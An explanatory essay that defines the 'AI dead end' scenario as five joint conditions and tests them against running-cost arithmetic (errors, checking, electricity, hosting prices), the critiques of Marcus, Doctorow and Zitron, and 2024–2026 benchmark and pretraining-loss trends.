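# The AI dead end scenario: what it would take for AI progress to stop and leave nothing useful behind

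## What the dead end scenario claims and what it requires

The AI dead end scenario is a possible future in which the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) stops improving and the systems companies have already built turn out to have no lasting use. The two parts need separate evidence, because progress could stop while existing systems remained useful.

### Frontier models, scaling and the two costs

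A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Each model stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training runs the model on a large body of data and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to make the model better at some objective, such as predicting the next word of a text. This takes a great deal of computing power, or "compute".

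Researchers found that models become more capable in a fairly predictable way when developers increase parameters, training data and compute together. They call these regularities scaling laws, and the practice of relying on them scaling. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries), reports that since 2010 frontier models have grown 2.4 times a year in parameters, 2.6 times in data and more than four times in training compute. The price of that compute rose 2.8 times a year between 2015 and 2024, or roughly ten-thousandfold over the nine years. The paper also cautions that scaling laws describe past data, and that no theory guarantees useful gains from the next increase.

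AI progress has sources other than scaling. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Since 2024, developers have also trained models to work through problems step by step, rewarding them when they reach answers that a computer can check. These models use more compute on each question. Progress would therefore stop completely only if several of its sources ran out at about the same time.

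Training cost is the one-off cost of making a model, and a company cannot recover this money once it is spent. Running cost is the cost of the chips, electricity and staff needed to answer requests with the finished model. Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, estimated from press reports of Anthropic's own late-year projections that in 2025 the company spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on the compute that served customers. Revenue was $4.5 billion and total expenses were about $9.7 billion, so the company lost about $5.2 billion. Without the training, revenue would have exceeded the computing bill for customers by $1.8 billion, at least for as long as the customers stayed. It is unclear how much of the other $2.9 billion in expenses a company with no new model to build would still have to pay.

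A company can therefore fail because of its training costs while its model remains worth running for somebody else. In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (2023), the writer Cory Doctorow, who is sceptical of AI, considered a new owner who buys a bankrupt company's model and servers for almost nothing. He argued that the owner would still have to pay for the electricity used by every query, so the model's survival would depend on whether enough customers would pay to keep the servers on.

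An open-weight model would remain available if its maker went bankrupt, because anyone can download the files containing its parameters and run it without the maker. Most of the best-known frontier models are not open-weight. Customers reach them over the internet, and the company can switch them off. Open-weight models trail the frontier, but the computer scientist Colin Raffel, in *When will language models be good enough?*, points to many reports that recent ones already make useful coding agents (programs that write and test software with little supervision) when developers set them up properly.

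### Three claims that share one phrase

People who call current AI a "dead end" usually mean that its methods will not lead to human-level intelligence. The best-known advocate of this view is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) describes him as seeing the language-model approach as essentially a dead end. LeCun argues that a system can only act intelligently if it can predict what its actions will lead to, and that models which learn from text lack the picture of the world this requires. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that each of the roughly two million nerve fibres from the eyes carries about one byte per second. The child has therefore taken in around 10<sup>14</sup> bytes through the eyes, about as much data as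 all the text a large language model sees in training. LeCun concludes that text alone provides too little information, and he has founded a company, AMI Labs, to build models of the physical world instead, which gives him a commercial interest in the argument.

The claim leaves open whether existing models are useful, and LeCun himself says they are. Interviewed in *AI for the Real World* by Annelies Gamble, an investor whose firm has a stake in AMI Labs, he said that today's models are useful and have a market, and singled out coding and mathematics as fields where they work well. SecurityWeek's *What If the Current AI Hype Is a Dead End?* gives a probability of 0.25 to a scenario it calls "Dead End AI", and says that machine learning may still have beneficial applications in that scenario. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* uses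 "dead end" in the same sense to describe a survey in which 76% of 475 researchers doubted that scaling would produce human-level AI.

Another group of writers claims that AI will stop improving, or nearly so, whatever level it has reached. Cal Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, compared the largest training runs to building a car and the later adjustments to tuning it. On his account, GPT-4 was a better car than GPT-3, but after that bigger runs stopped producing better cars and the companies turned to tuning the ones they had. Models have improved considerably since, so a stall that began now would begin from a higher level than Newport had in mind. The claim is only that there is a ceiling, which is compatible with wide use. In the scenario of stalled progress that Hobbs and colleagues describe, people go on adopting existing capabilities and building applications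 on them. They compare this to passenger aircraft, which airlines kept flying after their speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

In the full dead end scenario, AI stops improving and leaves nothing useful behind. Few people defend this whole claim. Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter critical of the technology industry, comes closest. In IT Brew's 2026 interview *'Complete hogwash'*, he says that "there really is no future for this tech". He argues that the industry has spent over a trillion dollars without finding a business model, and that the specialised chips in its data centres have almost no other use, apart from some 3D modelling that could never fill them. If he is right, the hardware would be left without a use, as the models would be. LeCun's position does not support this conclusion, because language models could fall forever short of human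 intelligence while accountants and programmers went on paying for them.

### What could remain after a stall

If progress did stop, the outcome could fall into one of three grades, and only the lowest is a dead end.

In the mildest version, AI falls short of expectations. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?*, noted that companies were valued in expectation of trillion-dollar markets while revenues were rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions. He thought that programmers would remain happy with the tools and that marketers who write a lot of copy would keep using them, but that these uses could not justify the valuations. The "Slow Burn" scenario in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, where progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected, is another example. Even a technology with hundreds of millions of users could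 disappoint in this sense, because the comparison is with forecasts and share prices rather than any particular level of use.

In the middle grade, AI becomes an ordinary tool, like spreadsheets. Offices everywhere depend on spreadsheets, but nobody expects next year's version to transform the economy. The "Plateau" scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, ends with similarly useful but narrow applications. This outcome may still disappoint investors who expected a revolution, even if clerks use the product every day.

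The lowest grade is negligible use. Only lasting use counts, meaning use that people or firms still choose, and pay the running cost of, ten years after the stall. Doctorow's comparison of past bubbles helps to show how a dead end differs from a crash that leaves something useful behind. The telecoms company WorldCom was a huge fraud, but its collapse left optical fibre that others could use. Cryptocurrency, in his account, left some programmers who had learned a good language and otherwise little of value. Doctorow leaned towards expecting large AI models to end like cryptocurrency, but he expected small models that run on ordinary computers to survive for low-value tasks where mistakes matter little, such as drawing a player's character for a role-playing game. If only these uses remained, use would be marginal and the outcome would count as a dead end, but it would not if the surviving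 models did a good share of the world's routine programming. Much of the disagreement is about where existing models fall between these two cases.

### The five conditions

A dead end in the full sense requires the following five conditions to hold together:

1. The capability of the best models stops rising and does not resume for a decade.
2. Existing models are not worth their running cost, apart from marginal uses.
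3. Better engineering around fixed models, whose own capability no longer changes, does not alter that.
4. Systems in use decay, or their owners withdraw them, faster than people adapt them.
5. The results that people have already produced with AI have little value.

Condition 1 is the stall. Hobbs and colleagues follow their stall only to 2030, which would be too short, since a pause of a few years followed by new gains is a delay. They name several possible causes. Progress could stall for technical reasons if more compute, data and reasoning training stopped making models better and no new method replaced them. It could stall for lack of money if investors refused to fund training runs that cost more each time. Governments could cause a stall by prohibiting larger training runs or by unintentionally making them impractical. Public caution could also hold back adoption and development.

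Condition 3 is necessary because a model is only one part of a working product. Developers can connect it to databases, let it test its own output, or redesign a job so that a person checks only the steps where the model tends to fail. Raffel suspects that, in one example from his own work, a weaker model with suitable tools would have done better than a stronger one that built its own. Hobbs and colleagues describe a variant of their stall in which general capability hardly improves but developers still make agents that do simple computer tasks reliably.

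Condition 4 is about upkeep. A model's files do not wear out, but they contain no information about events after its training, and the software around the model changes. The owner may also shut down the service. Open-weight models avoid only this last problem.

Condition 5 concerns output that would survive even if every model were switched off. By one estimate that Hobbs and colleagues cite, AI wrote 29% of the Python code that US programmers produced in December 2024. AI systems have also found improved algorithms for running data centres and designing chips. Conditions 1 to 4 are enough to make the systems themselves useless, but AI would leave nothing useful behind only if condition 5 also held.

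### How the conditions combine

The probability that all five hold is a product:

P(dead end) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second factor is the probability that existing models are not worth their running cost, given that progress has stalled. No factor can exceed 1, so adding a factor never raises the product, and the product is never larger than its smallest factor. The numbers in this table are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

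| Condition | Illustrative probability, given the conditions above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ten-year stall | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2. Not worth running | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 3. Engineering does not help | 0.7 | 0.042 |
| 4. Decay outpaces adaptation | 0.6 | 0.025 |
| 5. Past results worth little | 0.4 | 0.010 |

The product is about 1%, well below the smallest factor, 0.2. Even if the last three conditions were certain once the first two held, the probability would be only 6%. For the scenario to be as likely as not, the five factors would have to be around 0.87 each.

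Multiplying probabilities in this way can be unfair to the sceptic. Almost any future looks improbable if it is split into enough conditions and each is given a modest probability, and the error is worst when the conditions tend to occur together, as these do. Hobbs and colleagues report that some experts think models work mostly by sophisticated memorisation, with their vast knowledge hiding weak reasoning. Other researchers dispute this, and there is evidence that models do form and combine abstract concepts. But if the critics are right, and the weakness is worse than users have noticed, progress would be more likely to reach a limit, the models would be worth less than they seem, clever engineering would have less to work with, and the code already written would contain more hidden faults. Someone who gives conditions 2 and 5 a probability of 0.1 each and multiplies them as if they were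 independent gets 0.01. If condition 5 has a probability of 0.6 once condition 2 is true, the correct figure is 0.06. The factors therefore have to be conditional. This also makes a position like Zitron's at least coherent, since a person convinced that the models are worthless today has good reason to set most of the later factors high.

The cause of the stall can also be evidence about whether condition 2 holds. If investors withdraw because customers have stopped paying, that is a sign that it does. If a government stops development because it finds the models too powerful, that is evidence against condition 2. A technical ceiling, as the passenger aircraft suggests, is little evidence either way about the value of the technology that already exists.

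The conditions also differ in when anyone can check them. Nobody can confirm a ten-year stall until ten years have passed, although a single better model would end it. Conditions 3 and 4 depend on what engineers and owners will do later. Conditions 2 and 5 can be checked now, because people are already paying for the models, and the code and other results already exist. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so one may as well start with condition 2. If its probability, given the evidence, is 0.05, the probability of the whole scenario is at most 0.05, whatever one believes about the future of scaling.

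If condition 2 is false, a stall does not produce a dead end, because it leaves a product that people find worth paying to run. A model worth running in 2026 may be badly out of date in 2036, but paying customers give somebody a reason to maintain it. If the upkeep costs more than they will pay, the model is no longer worth its cost and condition 2 has become true. A government could also forbid people to run the models, but that would be suppressing something useful. The dead end scenario therefore depends first on whether existing models earn their running cost.

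## The argument that current AI is not worth its running cost

The most serious argument that existing models are not worth their running cost starts from their errors. A language model produces fluent text whether or not the content is true, and people call its confident falsehoods hallucinations. Finding these errors or living with their consequences costs money. Gary Marcus and Cory Doctorow each made an argument based on this cost in 2023, and Doctorow extended his in a 2026 book.

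### Errors and the work of checking

In August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, Marcus argued that the errors followed from the models' design, since they work by autocompletion and nothing in that process checks facts. He had been complaining about the fault for 22 years and saw no concrete reason to expect a fix soon. He also objected that the models could not reliably use outside tools such as the calculation service Wolfram Alpha, and that their behaviour changed from month to month, which made them poor components for a larger system.

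On this view, AI will last only in uses where mistakes are easy to spot or hardly matter. Programmers are trained to find and fix bad code, and marketers who write pages for search engines can accept mediocre copy. Lawyers cannot risk such mistakes, and a judge had already rebuked one who relied on ChatGPT for legal research. Web search was the only other use Marcus and the investor Roger McNamee could think of that looked economically compelling, and false answers were a large obstacle there. Students would keep using chatbots, but they have little money and would probably move to free open models.

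Marcus concluded that if the errors cannot be fixed, generative AI will probably not earn a trillion dollars a year. This claim is about valuations and is much weaker than condition 2, because a product can earn far less than that and still cover the cost of its servers.

Doctorow came closer to condition 2. In his 2023 essay he sorted the uses of AI by how much a mistake matters and how much the customer will pay. Pictures of game characters, stock art for cheap publications and help with cheating on homework are low-stakes, but customers pay little for them. Radiology, hiring and driving could bring in a lot of money, but a mistake there can ruin someone's life, so a person has to check the output. He could not think of a use that was both low-stakes and well paid.

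Doctorow's main example was radiology. He argued that to use AI safely, a radiologist should study each X-ray for as long as before, then compare their reading with the AI's and look again if the two differ. This would make readings more accurate but also more expensive, whereas AI companies were promising their customers savings. He also cited Cruise, a driverless-car company that employed 1.5 remote supervisors per car in place of one driver.

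Doctorow then considered the possible customers: people with low-stakes uses, firms willing to run risks in high-stakes work, and firms willing to pay extra for better high-stakes work. If they paid less in total than it cost to run the servers, gather new data and train new models, the large commercial AI companies would not survive. He doubted they would pay enough.

Programming does not fit this scheme well. It is well-paid work in which mistakes can be serious, yet programmers were already buying the tools because, as Marcus had explained, a competent programmer can often see or test whether code works. How easily someone can check an answer matters as much as the stakes do.

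### What Doctorow added in 2026

*The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (June 2026) takes its title from a distinction in automation theory. A centaur is a person who gets help from a machine, such as a driver whose car warns them when it drifts out of its lane. A reverse centaur is a person who has to assist the machine. Doctorow thinks AI works well for people who decide for themselves when to use it, and badly for those whose employers impose it.

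Doctorow put figures on the radiology example in Democracy Now!'s *How to Think About AI*, an interview about the book. In his example, a hospital employs ten radiologists, who together cost $3 million a year and each read a hundred X-rays a day. For another $1 million it could buy a system that occasionally flags an X-ray for a second look, which he says would be a real advance. He expects the system to be sold instead as a way to dismiss nine of the ten, save $2.7 million and leave the last one to approve the machine's readings. That person would also take the blame for whatever the machine missed, a role Doctorow describes with Dan Davies's phrase "accountability sink". With a thousand images to approve in an eight-hour day, the remaining radiologist would have about 29 seconds for each.

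Washington Monthly's review *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI* (2026) quotes his book as saying that chatbots "can help some workers, some of the time". Doctorow objects that nobody is going to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of that help. He also criticizes a Morgan Stanley estimate that AI will be worth $16 trillion. The calculation for radiology multiplies 32,000 American radiologists by an average salary of $360,000 and assumes that employers will pay AI companies 80% of the total, which comes to $9.2 billion. Similar calculations for every other industry produce the trillions, and all of them assume that AI replaces the worker.

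The book also criticizes the industry's unit economics, or what a company gains or loses on each additional customer. Doctorow says that AI companies lose more money with every new customer, whereas early websites became more profitable as they added users. He also says that each generation of models costs more to train and run. One reason he gives is that companies reduce errors by splitting a question into pieces and querying the model repeatedly about each piece. He expects most of the models to disappear when investors stop paying, because it "just won't be economical to keep the data centers running" (quoted in Ars Technica's *How to burst the AI bubble*).

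Doctorow does not think AI is useless. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* (2025), he describes searching for a remark he had heard on some podcast. He ran Whisper, an open speech-recognition model from OpenAI, over 30 hours of audio on his laptop without the fan switching on. He expects models of this kind to become a standard part of ordinary software. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety*, a reader's review of his book, reports that he also foresees and hopes for language models on local machines as a mundane tool for programmers and hobbyists. This would make AI more like the spreadsheet than like cryptocurrency, the comparison he leaned towards in 2023. His argument still points to a dead end only for the large models in data centres.

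### The argument as a formula

The net gain from using AI on one task is:

Net gain = w(t₀ − t₁) − c − eL

A worker earns w per minute and takes t₀ minutes to do a task without AI, or t₁ minutes with it, including checking. The running cost is c. In a share e of tasks, an error goes undetected and causes a loss L. The numbers below are invented and assume a worker who costs $1 a minute, a task that takes 30 minutes without AI, and a running cost of $0.50.

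| Case | Minutes with AI | Errors that slip through | Loss from each | Value of time saved | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap errors | 12 | 1% | $200 | $18 | $15.50 |
| Costly errors | 12 | 1% | $5,000 | $18 | −$32.50 |
| Full re-checking | 32 | none | – | −$2 | −$2.50 |

The first two rows differ only in the size of the loss per error, which is enough to turn a good purchase into a bad one. At a 1% error rate, AI breaks even when each error costs $1,750. If each error costs $5,000, the worker does better without AI once more than 0.35% of tasks go wrong. The last row is Doctorow's radiologist, who does the whole job and then spends two more minutes on the AI's output.

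The running cost has little effect on the gain in any of these rows. In the cheap-errors case, it could rise from $0.50 to $16 before the gain vanished. The running cost matters more in Doctorow's low-stakes uses, where no wage is involved and a customer might pay only a few cents for a picture.

The formula overstates the cost of AI's errors, because people make mistakes too. The right value for e is the error rate with AI minus the rate without it, which can be negative. If the worker alone would also let through errors in 1% of tasks, e is zero and the costly-errors case becomes a gain of $17.50. If the second opinion in the last row catches, once in every 2,000 tasks, a $5,000 mistake that the worker would have missed, it saves $2.50 a task, exactly enough to cover the loss. A missed tumour costs far more than $5,000, so a hospital that counted the harm to its patients might well want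 the system that Doctorow describes, though he doubts that hospitals buy on that basis.

### What would make the total negative

People can stop using AI for tasks where it wastes their time and keep using it for others, so a long list of bad uses does not make a model worthless. Condition 2 holds only if w(t₀ − t₁) is no larger than c + eL for nearly every common task. Since c is usually small, either checking and repairing the output must take about as long as doing the work without AI, or the errors people miss must cost as much as the saved time is worth.

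The argument would have to hold for programming, translation, drafting and document search all at once. It is hard to see how it could hold for tasks where an answer is slow to find but quick to check. Doctorow's podcast search is one example. Listening again would have taken up to 30 hours, but once he had the transcript, he only had to play the audio at the right moment to check the quotation. Tests can also check code quickly, although a test only catches the faults its author thought of.

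A sceptic can reply that users don't know their own net gain. They may underestimate the time they spend on corrections, and some faults appear only years later. The buyer may also not bear the loss, as in the hospital that blames its last radiologist. Payment is then weaker evidence of value than it looks, so controlled trials that time people with and without AI are very important. Over ten years, though, lawsuits and rework would reveal many hidden losses. If the losses fell entirely on outsiders, buyers would have no reason to stop, and a harmful technology would be in wide use.

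### When an owner would switch a model off

Under a standard rule in economics, a business that cannot recover its original investment should keep operating as long as its sales cover its operating costs, and shut down when they no longer do.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company spends $2 billion to train a model that earns $900 million a year and costs $500 million a year to run. After three years the model has earned $1.2 billion more than it cost to run, so the investors are still $800 million short and the company may go bankrupt. A buyer who pays $300 million for the model and the servers would make $400 million a year from the same customers. The buyer would switch the model off only if revenue fell below $500 million a year and the buyer could not cut costs enough, for example by dropping users who pay nothing.

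Doctorow's 2023 test is stricter than this because it requires customers to pay for new data and new models as well as for the servers. If their payments fell slightly short, the industry could no longer afford successors to its models and progress would stall (condition 1), but the existing models would still be worth running.

The chips already in place are a sunk cost, like training. In *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh*, Doctorow (2025) advised a university to prepare for a time when it could buy used AI chips for ten cents on the dollar. If he is right, a bust would reduce the cost of running the surviving models, which weakens his own prediction that the big ones will be shut down. But chips wear out and become obsolete, so over ten years revenue also has to cover replacing them.

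The rule does not help if each additional customer costs more to serve than they pay. *The "dogshit economics" of AI according to Cory Doctorow*, a blogger's reply whose title borrows a phrase from Ed Zitron, argues that this objection confuses the technology with the way companies currently sell it. It attributes the losses to the many users who pay nothing and to subscriptions sold cheaply to attract customers, and holds that customers who pay by usage cover their costs. The reply uses prices from 2025, so its argument can be checked again with prices and energy estimates from 2026.

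### The electricity bill

Doctorow's 2023 essay singled out electricity as the cost that would keep large models expensive even for the buyer of a bankrupt company.

Google says a typical text request to its Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, according to CBS News. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given a figure of 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query. These are the companies' own figures, but independent estimates are similar. The 2025 study *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* estimated a median of 0.31 Wh for large models in efficient data centres, and found that well-known public estimates had overstated energy use 4 to 20 times by assuming unrealistic operating conditions. Epoch AI estimates about 0.6 Wh for a short message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

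At an assumed electricity price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 0.31 Wh used for one answer costs about 0.003 cents. One dollar would cover the electricity for about 32,000 answers.

Harder requests use far more energy because the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The 2025 study estimates that long reasoning and agent work increase energy use more than tenfold. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) measured the energy AI chips used on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. Among models that scored above 80%, each correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 Wh, depending on the model and the hardware. At the same electricity price, 50 Wh costs half a cent.

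A coding agent may call its model hundreds of times in one session. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) estimates the energy used per token (a word or part of a word, the unit in which models read and write) and applies it to records of Couch's own sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) summarises Couch's daily use as equal to about 4,400 typical queries, with roughly the electricity of one dishwasher run. At 0.31 Wh a query, this is about 1.4 kilowatt-hours, or 14 cents. The tokens would have cost $15 to $20 at list prices, so electricity was about 1% of the bill. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from ordinary chatbot queries, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, the electricity would cost only $1.40 a day.

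Low demand could raise the energy used per query, because servers work most efficiently when they handle many requests together and a bust might leave them half empty. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that, on recent Nvidia hardware, an agent working through its steps one at a time used 63 times more energy per token of output than a fully loaded system. Multiplying a 0.31 Wh query by 63 gives a crude estimate of about 20 Wh, or a fifth of a cent of electricity. The owner of a half-empty data centre would have more trouble paying for idle chips than for power, and could respond by moving all the customers onto fewer machines.

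Electricity alone therefore does not make large models too expensive to run in 2026. Chips and staff cost more, and one has to look at prices to see those costs.

### What independent hosts charge

Hosts are companies that run open-weight models for customers. They did not pay to train the models, so their prices are a reasonable guide to running cost. They are in roughly the position of Doctorow's buyer, except that they pay full price for their chips.

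DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 1.6 trillion parameters. It needs a large cluster of chips, unlike the "little models" that Doctorow expected to survive on ordinary computers. DeepInfra's *DeepSeek V4 Pro Pricing (0813)* (2026), a price guide by one of the model's hosts, lists $1.30 per million input tokens and $2.60 per million output tokens in November. In one of the guide's examples, a code-review assistant reads 12,000 tokens and writes 2,000 for each request, so 10,000 requests cost $208, or about two cents each. Analysing a book-length document of 100,000 tokens costs 14 cents.

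Another host charges similar prices for a different model. Doubleword's *GLM 5.3* lists $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output, and half those prices for customers who can wait a day. The same code review would cost about 2.6 cents there.

Long agent tasks cost much more. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares eight providers of the model on test tasks that take 12 to 44 minutes each. DeepSeek itself is the cheapest at $1.77 per task, and the most expensive provider costs up to 7.6 times as much, or about $13.50. Using these figures instead of $0.50 reduces the gain in the cheap-errors case from $15.50 to $14.23 with the cheapest provider and about $2.50 with the most expensive. Doctorow is right that the newer ways of using models cost more per task. If a programmer uses $20 of tokens a day and their time costs $1 a minute, the tool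 has to save them 20 minutes a day, after the time spent checking its work, to cover its cost.

V4 Pro is also some way behind the best closed models, which have higher prices and secret running costs. Willison listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 at $5 per million tokens of input and $30 per million of output. At those prices, the code review costs 12 cents. That includes whatever OpenAI adds for training and profit, so the running cost is probably lower, unless the company sells below cost.

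### Whether subsidy distorts the prices

Hosts might be selling at a loss too. DeepInfra has just raised $107 million from investors, and a young company may spend such money on low prices to gain market share. Five of the other hosts charge $3.96 for output, the same as DeepSeek's peak price, which suggests that they copy DeepSeek's prices rather than setting their own from their costs. Chip rents could also include a hidden subsidy, if a data-centre company with easy credit charges less than it will need to replace the chips. In each case the price would rise when the investment ended.

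The blogger who replied to Doctorow doubts that hosts have much reason to lose money to win customers, since those customers can switch to another host at any time. According to DeepInfra's guide, one service makes switching easy by offering V4 Pro from 20 providers through one account and moving traffic between them when one fails.

A better check is to estimate the cost directly. *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, models what it costs a large cloud company to serve V4 Pro when each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. It estimates $1.41 per million tokens on Nvidia's B300 chips, and $2.10 and $5.92 on two other Nvidia systems. DeepInfra charges an average of $1.44 per million for the same mixture, if SemiAnalysis counts input and output tokens alike. SemiAnalysis also appears to assume a speed of 200 tokens a second for each user,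 while DeepInfra delivers about 65. Slower service costs less to provide because more users can share a chip.

DeepInfra's price is therefore about equal to the modelled cost on the best hardware and below it on the others, so DeepInfra could be subsidising it modestly. Even if the true cost were ten times the price, the code review would cost only 21 cents, or about 13 seconds of a worker's time at $1 a minute.

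### The reply that the argument is out of date

One reply to Marcus and Doctorow is that they were judging the models of 2023. Marcus complained that models could not reliably use outside tools, and by November 2026 all eight providers of V4 Pro offered tool use as a standard feature. DeepSeek reports that the model's score on the programming test DeepSWE rose from 12.8 to 62.7 between its April and August versions. Better models make fewer errors and leave less to repair. In the costly-errors case, cutting the rate of undetected errors from 1% to 0.1% turns the loss of $32.50 into a gain of $12.50.

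The counter-reply is that cheaper output still has to be checked, which costs money. If the running cost in the table fell to zero, the costly-errors case would still lose $32 and full re-checking would still lose $2. Fewer errors would not necessarily help either. As long as the user cannot tell which answers are wrong, somebody has to read all of them, and it is harder to stay alert when there is one fault in a thousand pages than when there is one on every page. Doctorow calls this loss of alertness automation blindness, and cites research in *The Lancet* on endoscopists who lost much of their expertise after using AI routinely. If that happened widely, people would get worse at checking just as their employers came to depend on their checks.

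The saving comes when a user can stop checking answers, which makes sense once errors are expected to cost less than checking does. Suppose that checking an answer takes ten minutes, and so costs $10, and would catch every error. If an error costs $200, checking is a waste of money once fewer than 5% of answers are wrong. If an error costs $5,000, the threshold is 0.2%. The user also has to know that the error rate is below the threshold. As a rule of thumb, it takes about 1,500 similar tasks in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.2%. A firm that processes thousands of near-identical invoices can find this out in a week, but a lawyer whose cases all differ may never be able to.

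The counter-reply is therefore strong for work where mistakes are serious, checking is hard and each task is different. It is much weaker where a computer can run the check or a mistake does little harm. In 2023 Marcus and Doctorow gave examples to support their view of which kind of work is more common, but neither measured how long people spend checking or how many errors they miss.

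## Measurements of whether AI progress is stopping

Condition 1 is a ten-year stall, and measurements from 2026 can only show whether one has begun. Epoch AI maintains a score that combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes a running estimate of the length of tasks that models can complete. Both measures were still rising quickly in November 2026.

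### What a stall would look like

The figure to watch is the highest score any model has reached by a given date. In a stall, this record would stay flat for much longer than the usual wait between improvements, on several measures at once, while the leading companies kept releasing models. A single disappointing release does not show a stall, because it leaves the record unchanged.

Epoch AI lists thirteen models that set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between September 2024 and June 2026. The longest wait between records was 104 days, from OpenAI's o1 to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and every model that Epoch AI lists for July and August scored lower, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The trend line through the earlier records had reached 165 by September, so an observer who looked only at those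 months could have concluded that progress had plateaued.

Epoch AI also calculates the range in which the next record should fall with 90% probability. The lower edge of that range passed 162.5 in mid-September, so a record still at 162.5 after that would have been a first statistical hint of a slowdown. By 11 November, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had raised the record to 169 and Claude Fable 5.2 to 174. The trend value for that week was 168, with a range of roughly 164 to 174. The trend rises by about 14 points a year, so Fable 5.2 arrived about five months ahead of it.

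Scores on a single benchmark can also level off because models have nearly reached the highest score possible. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 455* that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a test of programming ability. Every benchmark contains some mistakes, which limit how high scores can meaningfully go. In ImageNet, a set of labelled pictures, about 6% of the validation labels are wrong or ambiguous. Once scores get close to such a limit, a plateau reflects the test and isn't evidence that AI progress has stopped. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier in early 2026 and that Fable 5 scored 88%, which leaves little room to measure further gains on that tier.

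*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the deeper problem that AI capability has no proper unit. One more point on a benchmark may be a trivial gain or an enormous one, so no existing scale can show how much faster or slower progress has become. This is a good reason to be wary of precise claims about acceleration, including the 14 points a year. It matters less for condition 1, because a complete stall means that no new model is better than the old ones, and benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, even when the size of the gap means little.

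### Two walls that people announced

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Other outlets described similar disappointments at other companies, and many people concluded that scaling had reached its limits. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored about two points above the slow trend of the models before it, which had gained about 6 points a year. But it scored five points below o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason step by step before answering and released two months earlier. Models of this kind have set every record since and have gained 14 points a year.

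The reports were right about one source of progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal figures for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The measure is log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct token)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens in a text the model has not seen. A lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to 40%. The score then hardly changed for almost three years. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets the figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and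 GPT-5.2, with nearly all of OpenAI's gains in that period coming from later training and the move to reasoning. Pretraining, an important source of progress, had almost stopped contributing, but the ECI record still rose from 126 to 155 over the same period because another source had replaced it.

Progress in pretraining then recovered. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. However, OpenAI measured this only on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible.

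The second announcement came with GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users found the model underwhelming, and Newport's essay about AI not getting much better appeared that month. GPT-5 scored 150.0, almost exactly on trend for its release date. It was 24 points above the original GPT-4, a larger gap than the 13 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Part of the disappointment probably came from the name, which led people to expect a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI had already released much of the improvement in o1 and o3.

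| Model | Release | ECI score | Trend value at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 143.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 |

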